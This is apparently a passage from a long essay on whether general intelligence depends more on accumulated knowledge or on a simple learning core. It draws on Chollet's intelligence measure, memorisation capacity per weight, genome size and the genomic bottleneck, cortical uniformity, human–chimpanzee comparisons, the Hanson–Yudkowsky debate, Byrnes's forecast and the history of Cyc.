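Benchmark scores count neither. When *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 a score of 57%, the figure shows what the system could do on the chosen tests, but not how much related material it had practised on. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and proposed a formula. In simplified form, each task contributes:

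(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

The last three terms are all fractions of the same length, that of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- *Priors* are the part of this solution that the system already contains before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up over all the steps.
- *Generalization difficulty* is the part that would still be missing if someone had the untrained system and the shortest program that gets all the practice examples right.

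The full formula also gives more weight to tasks that people value more and averages over the different courses of training a system might receive.

Suppose the shortest good solution to a task has 1,000 bits and three systems reach a skill of 1. The first system's designers put in 800 of those bits by hand. The other two start with 100 bits and learn the rest, but one of them learns slowly.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
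|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The slow learner's experience is greater than 1 because relevant information counts again if the system didn't absorb it the first time. Priors and experience add up to the same total for the preloaded system and the quick learner, since each had to get all 1,000 bits from one or the other. The preloaded system gets a low result because its designers left it little to work out.

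Only relevant knowledge counts against a system. Knowing the capital of Peru adds almost nothing to a model's priors for a puzzle about coloured blocks. With an LLM, however, two people could apply the formula correctly to the same model and get different results, because the result depends on when the measurement starts. What the model learns from its general training on text counts as experience if the measurement starts before that training. If it starts afterwards, the same knowledge counts as priors, and the generalization difficulty may be lower.

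Chollet wanted to control for built-in knowledge about the world, such as the idea that objects persist, but not for built-in assumptions about how to learn, which he regarded as part of intelligence itself. He admitted that the boundary was partly subjective, since the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could belong on either side.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it uses description lengths. Chollet offered it mainly as a guide to designing tests, and in the same paper he introduced ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to require only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and space. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The objection matters because a system that did nearly all mental work using an enormous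 built-in store of knowledge would be AGI, but might still score very low on Chollet's formula.

### A program, its weights and its text

Bytes are a cruder unit, but anyone can count them. Karpathy's 200-line training program is about 9,000 bytes, assuming an average of 45 characters a line. It trains a model to invent names, using a list of 32,000 real ones. The list is about 224,000 bytes, at about seven bytes a name, but training reads only 1,000 of the names.

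Mistral Large 4, a model that anyone can download, is at the other end of the scale. Mistral (2026), a French company, lists 1.05 trillion weights for it, which take up 2.1 terabytes at 16 bits each. The table's estimate of its training text is based on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for its largest model, at about four bytes per token.

| | Karpathy's model | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|
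| Core training program, in Karpathy's version | about 9 kilobytes | about 9 kilobytes |
| Weights at 16 bits | 8.4 kilobytes | 2.1 terabytes |
| Training text | 224 kilobytes | about 130 terabytes (assumed) |

The program and the weights are about the same size in Karpathy's model, while the weights in Mistral's are more than 200 million times the size of the core program. By this measure, nearly everything in a large model is learned content, but each row has its own problems.

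The size of the program doesn't include the software it depends on. *Micro-GPT art project by Andrej Karpathy*, an annotated version, shows that the program imports standard Python libraries to find its data file, calculate logarithms and shuffle names. The Python interpreter that runs it is much larger than the program itself. These omissions barely change the comparison, because ordinary software is still tiny next to 2.1 terabytes and contains nothing about names. Leaving out the data would be more misleading, since the program can't produce a plausible name until it has been trained on some. A commercial system needs much more code than Karpathy's version, to train efficiently and to connect the finished model to tools.

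The size of a model's weight file depends on how precisely engineers store each weight. Storing each weight in 8 bits would halve Mistral's file to about one terabyte, possibly with little loss of knowledge. The training text is even more redundant, because web pages repeat the same facts thousands of times.

Description length would remove the redundancy, but it doesn't count the computation needed to produce a network's weights. Anyone with the training program, the data and the random numbers used in training could in principle recreate the weights, so their description length can't be much greater than the total length of those three. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, so the rules of Go, a training program and a short starting value for the random numbers would be enough to recreate its weights. By description length, it contains hardly any more than its designers put in.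 Yet its skill at Go took a great deal of computing to produce and is useful for little else, so it is content in the sense of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. To measure such content, researchers have to look at what the finished network has stored.

### How much a weight can hold

Researchers can measure storage by training a network on made-up facts whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people, choosing details such as the date of birth, university and employer at random. With 300 possible universities, naming the right one takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. All the random details together come to about 48 bits per person, not counting the name. The same biography written out in six English sentences takes up more than 300 bytes, or over 2,400 bits, because most of the text is grammar and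 wording that every biography shares.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks could store about 2 bits of such knowledge per weight if each fact came up 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it came up 100 times. Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 did not lower this capacity, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per weight. The models could also answer questions about the facts, so they had done more than memorise sentences. Useless text reduced capacity much more than low precision did. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, capacity for useful facts that came up 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special symbol reduced the loss to a factor of two.

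Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so each sequence contains 704 bits. A model can compress text by giving short codes to tokens to which it assigns a high probability. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10 bits. If a trained model can encode one of its training sequences in 100 bits, it has memorised the other 604.

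As Morris and colleagues added more sequences, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra space went unused.

Other experiments have given different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar test with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a trained model, and obtained 2.00 bits per weight in one case and zero in several others. An adapter can learn something and still measure zero. In one of the zero cases, training cut the average code length for unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but the method counts only training sequences with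 codes below 704 bits, and none were that short.

Mistral Large 4 could hold about 260 gigabytes of facts at 2 bits per weight, or about 470 gigabytes at 3.6 bits, which is between an eighth and a quarter of its file size. These figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with up to 20 million weights, and Mistral's has over 50,000 times as many. Mistral's model also uses only about 5% of its weights at each step, a design that reduced capacity by a factor of 1.3 in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests. Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of the size of the assumed training text, so the model could not have memorised all of that text word for word unless the text was extremely repetitive.

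Capacity is also different from understanding. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, and storing them at 11 bits each takes 11 million bits. The rule for addition takes a few lines and also works for larger numbers, so a network that replaces the table with the rule can add more numbers while storing less. Morris and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on real text, which first memorised individual passages and began to do better on new text only when the training set exceeded their capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't store every passage has to store what the passages share.

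Nobody has a reliable figure for how many facts a general mind would need. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into a model with 7 billion weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights if the model saw each fact 100 times. Fewer repetitions would explain only a factor of two in the gap between these estimates, based on Allen-Zhu and Li's figures. The rest must come from differences in what the two sources contain and in how the researchers counted a fact as learned.

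## What brains and genomes show

The human brain is the only system everyone accepts as generally intelligent. People inherit its design through their DNA, so the size of the human genome gives a rough upper limit on how much built-in knowledge a general mind needs. Yudkowsky and others have used this limit to argue that the brain's design must be fairly simple.

### How much design fits in a genome

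DNA is a long chain of base pairs, each of which can take one of four forms, so recording each one takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so the inherited design of the whole body fits in about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about 2,700 times as much space.

In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky gave a similar figure of 750 megabytes for the human genome (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). He called most of it repetitive and "almost certainly junk", and inferred that the brain is not a very complicated artifact. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had earlier removed the repeats, including one sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times, and arrived at 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word (*ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Edge).

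Ordinary compression does not come close to Kurzweil's figure. The repeated sequences have mutated separately over millions of years, and the best DNA compression programs still need about 1.6 bits per base pair, or some 620 megabytes in total. His figure therefore assumes that the differences between the copies are meaningless. Most of them probably are, but a safer method is to compare the genomes of different mammals and count only the DNA that natural selection has kept from changing. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated in 2014 that this was about 8% of the human genome, or roughly 62 megabytes.

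Nobody knows how much of that concerns the brain. Most genes are active there, but many of them have the same function in other organs, and the genome also contains the instructions for hair follicles, livers and bones.

Critics of the argument also point out that a genome does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg reads it using proteins and structures from the mother, and each new protein folds according to the laws of physics. A short genome could therefore produce a complicated brain, because the length needed depends on the machinery that reads it, just as description length depends on the programming language. An engineer writing a mind in Python couldn't rely on protein chemistry and may need far more than 775 megabytes of code. But the cells of mice and even mushrooms read DNA with much the same machinery as ours, so it probably contains little that is specific to human thought.

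Even a firm limit would leave the main question open. At 45 characters a line, 775 megabytes would hold about 17 million lines of code, and Kurzweil's 23 million bytes would hold half a million. Either amount could fit one elegant learning method or thousands of specialised modules. A design's length also doesn't show how many insights it contains. The limit does rule out the genome containing a complete wiring diagram of the brain.

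### The genomic bottleneck

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, calculated how much information a full wiring diagram of the brain would contain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron at the end of each connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the diagram needs about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the *genomic bottleneck*.

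The genomes of very small animals have room to list every connection between their neurons. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a full table of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is only about thirty times as long, which is too short to list the human brain's connections, so it must contain rules for growing them instead. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size.

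Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, rather than learned from experience by a compact algorithm in the genome, because many animals function well long before they could have learned to. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In Zador's view, evolution accumulated this knowledge over many generations and compressed it into rules for wiring the brain.

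Learning then builds on the inherited structure. Young rats form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but what each map contains depends on where the rat goes. Zador notes that humans may spend longer learning than any other animal. The examples of spiders and colts therefore support the claim that innate knowledge can be elaborate more strongly than the claim that human intelligence depends on it.

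Shuvaev and Zador's group later tested whether useful skills could pass through a bottleneck in artificial networks. They repeated three steps:

1. Train a large network on a task for a short time.
2. Train a much smaller network, the "genome", to reproduce the large network's weights. It receives labels for two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the smaller network's approximations, and start again.

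They then tested the large network with weights straight from the genome and no further training. Guessing would have scored 10% on both tasks.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Uncompressed network after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| Small photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

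In the video game *BeamRider*, a network kept nearly all its skill at up to about 3,500-fold compression. A network controlling a simulated running cheetah was harder to compress. Shuvaev and colleagues report excellent results at 4.9-fold compression and a modest decline beyond that. But the compressed networks made the cheetah run normally, whereas uncompressed ones often earned high rewards by making it tumble along or slide on its back. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by half.

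These experiments show that a small set of numbers can produce a much larger network that works from the start, but they still differ greatly from biology. Real genomes achieve 400,000-fold compression, which current technology can't match, according to the laboratory's announcement, reprinted by SciTechDaily. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that the training method is also unrealistic, because what each network learns is passed back into its genome. Networks like these also have more weights than they need, since engineers can often delete 90% of them with little loss.

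The results bear more directly on the difference between inheriting knowledge and inheriting a better way to learn. On the photographs, the compressed network inherited enough skill to start far ahead, but it then improved at the same rate as a network that had reached that level from random weights.

The compressed weights carried both general and domain-specific content, so a bottleneck does not automatically remove the latter. Shuvaev and colleagues moved weights from the photograph network to a network for reading house numbers. When they transferred only the first two of the nine layers, the new network learned faster with the compressed weights than with the originals. When they transferred only the last two compressed layers, it learned more slowly than a network with random weights, presumably because those layers held features specific to the photographs. The digit network's genome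 also did not help with recognising clothes.

### One learning method or many parts

People have looked hardest for a general learning method in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that its newer part, the neocortex, consists of many copies of one basic circuit. On this view, the circuit does the same kind of processing everywhere, and an area handles vision or hearing because of what it connects to. Zador calls the idea long-standing speculation but adds that the visual and auditory cortex are wired quite similarly.

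Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested the idea by redirecting nerves in newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, and formed a map of those angles. In experiments published in 2000, ferrets also behaved as if they saw the lights that activated the redirected pathway. Brain tissue that normally processes one sense can evidently learn to process another. However, the map was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex. Vision and hearing may also be unusually similar tasks, so the experiment does not show that one circuit could learn grammar or planning.

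The evidence for specialised parts comes largely from brain damage and from infants. People who lose the brain's fusiform face area have lasting difficulty with faces, and damage to certain other areas impairs language. Zador also cites findings that infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. He concludes that the ability to process faces has an innate basis, while each individual learns which faces to recognise.

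But specialisation in an adult need not be innate. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area, yet literate people have one in much the same place. Face areas may also depend on experience. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas and looked at hands more than at faces. This conflicts with the earlier finding of an inborn preference for faces. It suggests that at least some specialised areas acquire their function through learning, even though they form in predictable places.

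Infants may also start with some knowledge of objects. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen rotating towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the box should have filled, as if they expected the hidden box to still be there. Critics have suggested that infants simply like watching the larger movement. Even if the original interpretation is right, five months is enough time to learn something about objects, so the result is weaker evidence of built-in knowledge than the behaviour of a newborn colt.

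Overall, the evidence fits a widely shared learning circuit with inherited connections that steer it towards useful subjects. That would favour a simple recipe, but even if the whole cortex runs one algorithm, its size doesn't show that the brain's other parts are optional. As Hanson told AI Impacts, most programs spend most of their time on a few lines of code. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of those lines would fill most of the space. Someone could therefore understand a simple structure that makes up 90% of the brain's volume and still miss most of the design, because thousands of rarely used parts might take up the rest.

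### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, and only the human line built cities. Yudkowsky treats the difference as evidence that a change in brain design can be extremely powerful. Hanson attributes the difference to culture, and thinks a human who grew up without it would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

On Hanson's account, the crucial ability was to sit next to someone, watch what they did and do the same. That takes good observation, a way to map another body's movements onto one's own and fine control of the hands. Chimpanzees have all of these to some degree, but not quite enough. *Debating Yudkowsky* adds that language made human culture more precise and free hands gave people more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until such abilities support it well enough.

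A simple model shows how a small improvement in passing on knowledge could have a large effect. Suppose each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fixed share of all it knows. If that share is half, the total levels off at 20 techniques. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% it levels off at 1,000, even though each generation still invents only ten.

Yudkowsky's other point was that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson replied that they don't do simple jobs either, although they seem intelligent enough for them. People have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most animals refuse to take orders. This explains why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs, but it does little to explain why they don't do science.

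Comparisons of humans and chimpanzees favour Hanson on architecture. In 2009, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected in a typical primate brain of that size. Zador knows of no evidence that human brains use any fundamentally new principle absent in mice. The genetic difference is also small, with humans and chimpanzees differing at about 35 million single base pairs. If half of those changes occurred in the human line, a list of their positions and new values would take about 23 megabytes. That figure excludes longer insertions and deletions, and most of the changes it covers probably have no effect.

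Some behavioural evidence also suggests that copying is important. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but far better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. The experimenters were human, which may have disadvantaged the chimpanzees on the social tests. Older children also outperform chimpanzees on the physical problems, and the tests can't separate the effects of schooling and language from those of brain growth.

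If the human brain is an enlarged primate brain, Yudkowsky's case for a powerful new design is weaker. Hanson's picture of intelligence as a collection of specific tools is weaker too, because a design that becomes capable of physics when it grows looks a lot like a general method. Evolution may have found the essential ideas long before humans existed. A participant in a later online discussion suggested that rats might already have them all, and that evolution then needed time to solve practical problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood. By contrast, an AI researcher could enlarge a network by changing one number. Zador similarly thought that the gap between mouse and human intelligence might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse.

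Hanson's threshold also means that modest changes can have sudden and lopsided results, though he doubts this will happen with AI. He answers that chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor trade with humans, while latecomers to farming and industry could do both and still made large gains. On this argument, the danger that one AI project will leave everyone else behind depends less on the size of its discovery than on whether rivals can use it too.

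### The common factor in test scores

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. When people take a wide range of mental tests, a single common factor usually accounts for about 40% to 50% of the differences in their scores. Language models' scores also show a common factor. Yudkowsky sees the human factor as a sign that some general feature of the brain's design makes people better at everything.

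Hanson offers two possible explanations besides mating patterns. Abilities may help one another, or brains may differ in some general resource, such as an aspect of their chemistry. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a common factor can appear even when no general ability exists. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small independent parts that vary from person to person, and each test draws on a random 400 of them. Two tests will share about 160 parts, which gives their scores a correlation of 160 ÷ 400, or 0.4. Every pair of tests will show roughly this correlation, so a statistician will find a strong common factor.

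Genetic studies fit the idea of many small contributions. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues linked 205 regions of the genome to differences in test scores, and the common variants in such regions typically have tiny effects. But we can't infer much about which components a mind needs, or how many, from either the common factor or the genetic results, because both concern differences between people. A learning algorithm that everyone shares would contribute nothing to those differences, however important it is.

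### Byrnes's simple core

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, combined several of these arguments into a forecast. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as about 100 million repeating units that run a more or less uniform learning algorithm, starting from random settings. Even if that is wrong, he argues, the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution changed it little after the human line split from the chimpanzees'. With that one design, humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

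Byrnes thinks a design can be simple and still take a long time to find. For example, researchers were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others provided an elegant framework. He guesses that AI built on the brain's principles will arrive in 5 to 25 years, and that training it to human level will take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Once such AI does anything that looks impressive and clearly relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to follow within about two years, after only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

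Byrnes's forecast depends on brain-like AI starting from nothing. Language models became impressive early because they imitate human text, but he expects brain-like AI to learn without that shortcut, much as AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. It would attract little attention until it did useful work that language models couldn't. By then, he argues, its developers would already have solved every problem that could hold it back. It would not know everything at first, but it would learn any subject it needed faster and more deeply than a person could. Byrnes therefore expects it to acquire a great deal of content without anyone putting it in by hand.

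Byrnes left two of his premises largely undefended. One is that language models will never reach AGI themselves, however much developers add to them. The other is his low estimate of the computing power AGI needs, which he bases on his views about what the brain computes. A reader objected that storing the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, far more than fits on the single gaming graphics card that Byrnes thinks might be enough.

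In the most detailed reply, the author accepted that a simple core might exist but denied that it would lead to a sudden jump. The author wrote that thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from the idea to today's systems took years of research. The author predicted that researchers would have an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one, and that someone would run it on a huge cluster of computers. That system would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The author also disputed the board-game comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and the author estimated that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's.

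Another participant argued from evolution, which improves a design through small changes and generally keeps only those that help. If evolution produced the brain's algorithm this way, the algorithm must combine many innovations that were each useful when they appeared, and researchers should be able to benefit from them one at a time. The participant admitted that one of those innovations could still provide most of the value. A further reply was that researchers may not find the innovations in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

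Byrnes answered that partial versions could exist without affecting his forecast, because he starts counting only when the new AI does something existing methods can't. His critics expected developers to reach that point early by combining an incomplete version with a language model. He doubted this would work. He thought the cortex's algorithm was the part that mattered, and that AI companies already knew about the brain's other useful components, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and used them where they helped.

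## Knowledge written by hand

Anyone who thinks intelligence is mostly knowledge can test the idea by writing that knowledge down. AI researchers began doing this after their first general problem-solving programs stalled, and one of them, Doug Lenat, continued for almost forty years.

### From general search to expert rules

In 1957 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its method of solving problems separate from its facts about any particular problem. The method had three steps:

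1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find an important difference.
2. Look up an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make whatever it requires the new goal and start again.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with the task of taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which driving reduces. If the car's battery is dead, getting a new one becomes the next goal.

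By 1969 the program had handled eleven kinds of problem, mostly puzzles and exercises in logic. For each kind, people had to write down the possible actions and which differences each one reduced. Without such good guidance, a search quickly becomes impractical. If there are ten possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step sequences, and a computer checking a billion a second would need over 3,000 years to try them all.

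Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning. This became known as the knowledge principle, and programs built on it were called expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used a few hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. One rule was roughly that if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is evidence of strength 0.7 that the bacteria are *Bacteroides*.

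MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the bacteria were *Bacteroides*, it collected the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions, using other rules or asking the doctor. If one rule supported the conclusion with strength 0.7 and another with strength 0.4, MYCIN started at 0.7 and closed 40% of the remaining gap to certainty, which gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

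In a 1979 evaluation, specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford medical faculty members. The result supports the knowledge principle within one narrow field. Such programs had no general knowledge to use outside their fields, so a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in a rusty car if a user entered its reddish spots as a symptom.

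### What Lenat learned from Eurisko

Lenat had started on the other side. His 1976 program AM explored mathematics with 115 starting concepts and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly less strict version might be more interesting. AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, although Lenat had to recognise and name these discoveries. AM then stopped producing interesting results.

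Lenat designed Eurisko to avoid this by letting it invent and revise its own heuristics. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the game *Traveller*, in which players design fleets of warships. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow, heavily armoured ships carrying many small weapons. It won, the organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982. Eurisko relied on help from Lenat, who removed bad heuristics every morning and credited himself with 60% of the win. Lenat's last opponent in 1981 had arrived at a similar design without Eurisko.

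Eurisko also stopped producing new ideas. Lenat inferred that any set of heuristics leads to a limited number of discoveries, even if it includes heuristics for finding new heuristics. He thought people keep making discoveries because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was held back by the same lack of common sense in its programs.

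Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but drew a different lesson from it. He thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people move quickly through a large space of possibilities. Eurisko's failure fits both explanations, because a program can stall when it lacks facts or a better way to find and use them.

### How Cyc works

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He planned for his staff to enter common sense by hand until the system had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading and talking to people. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run its own experiments. The staff began with encyclopedia articles, but soon realised that they mainly needed to enter the knowledge that the articles left out because every reader already had it.

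In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) explain how the staff found such knowledge. The staff searched random pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. When a text says that someone led a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The reader must therefore know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. A staff member would make each fact as general as possible while keeping it usually true, for example by changing "horses have heads" to "animals have heads". This led to related facts, such as that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life.

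The staff wrote each statement, or *assertion*, in a logical language. "People love their children" becomes:

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

In words, for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Lenat and Marcus show how to use this assertion to decide whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so the person loves her.
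2. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment, and the person sees it happen.
3. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is probably smiling.

The program reaches this answer by assuming that the person is not smiling and deriving a contradiction. It can then give the whole chain of reasoning as its explanation. The logic is sound, but the rules have exceptions, so longer chains are more likely to go wrong. If an argument depended on a hundred independent rules that each held 99% of the time, all of them would hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, though some steps may not use rules that have exceptions.

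General assertions saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. Cyc would have needed tens of millions of separate assertions to record that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of living thing. Instead, the staff gave it the biological classification and the rule that two groups have no members in common unless one belongs to the other. A general principle can replace a huge number of specific facts, but only where the subject has a similarly orderly structure.

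Cyc moved from one general reasoning method to many specialised ones. A general theorem prover could in principle work on every assertion, but it was extremely slow, so the team added faster programs for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations or working out whether one place lies inside another. Cyc had 20 of these programs by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. Lenat eventually noticed that the general prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off, with no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

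Many specific tools outperformed a general one here, which fits Hanson's view very well. But a theorem prover only derives consequences from the statements it is given, so its failure is little evidence about general methods of learning.

### The cost and the uses

Lenat and Marcus say Cyc's knowledge base contains tens of millions of hand-written assertions and took 2,000 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's 2025 critical history, *Cyc*, gives 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million.

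These figures are close to Turing's estimate that writing a thinking machine's program by hand would take 3,000 person-years and produce about 10⁹ binary digits. If the average assertion links three terms from a vocabulary of a million, it takes about 60 bits, so 30 million assertions take about 1.8 × 10⁹ bits. Cyc therefore came close to a full trial of the method Turing had rejected as too slow.

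Cyc had some paying customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that sought Cyc's help, with tasks such as preventing terrorism and detecting insider trading. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), doctors at the clinic could search for study patients by typing requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a pericardial window is a type of heart operation). The system was meant to explain why it had chosen each patient.

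Lenat later said that this project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, common knowledge carried over to a specialised field. Outsiders can't check this, because the company published little about its commercial work. Some former employees have written anonymously that programmers often hand-built the algorithms behind results that Lenat attributed to general reasoning.

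Cyc had more influence than its sales suggest. Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team who later worked at Google, told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and organise hierarchies, have affected most people's lives. But none of these uses required anything like general intelligence.

### Hanson defends Cyc

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had built Eurisko "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson commented that Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with Lenat's theory, and Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his own earlier posts. Hanson then defended Cyc in "I Heart CYC", published on 1 December according to MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, a later discussion of it. He found Lenat's theory plausible. It holds that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people must enter knowledge by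 hand until the systems can learn well for themselves. Hanson accepted that critics might be right about Cyc's logical format or its secrecy, but thought any project of that size would attract such disputes. He also said Cyc gave little reason for optimism about human-level AI soon, because it still held such a small fraction of common sense.

One argument in the posts Yudkowsky had listed was that a label such as "Horse" means something to the programmer but not to the program. If someone replaced every label with a meaningless code such as G1757, the program would work as before. A reader answered that enough statements about G1757 would leave only one sensible interpretation, much as a long coded message has only one sensible decoding. This reply answers the worry about meaning in principle but doesn't explain how a program would use the knowledge.

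In the comments, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain has a far more sophisticated architecture than Cyc. He concluded that storing the sentence didn't show that Cyc was close to understanding it. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't, and that researchers should pursue whichever weak abilities might lead to stronger ones.

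Another participant pointed out that hundreds of books could help a motivated beginner become a strong amateur at Go, but nobody had yet written a program that played at that level. On this view, the difficult part is building the mechanism that turns written information into skill.

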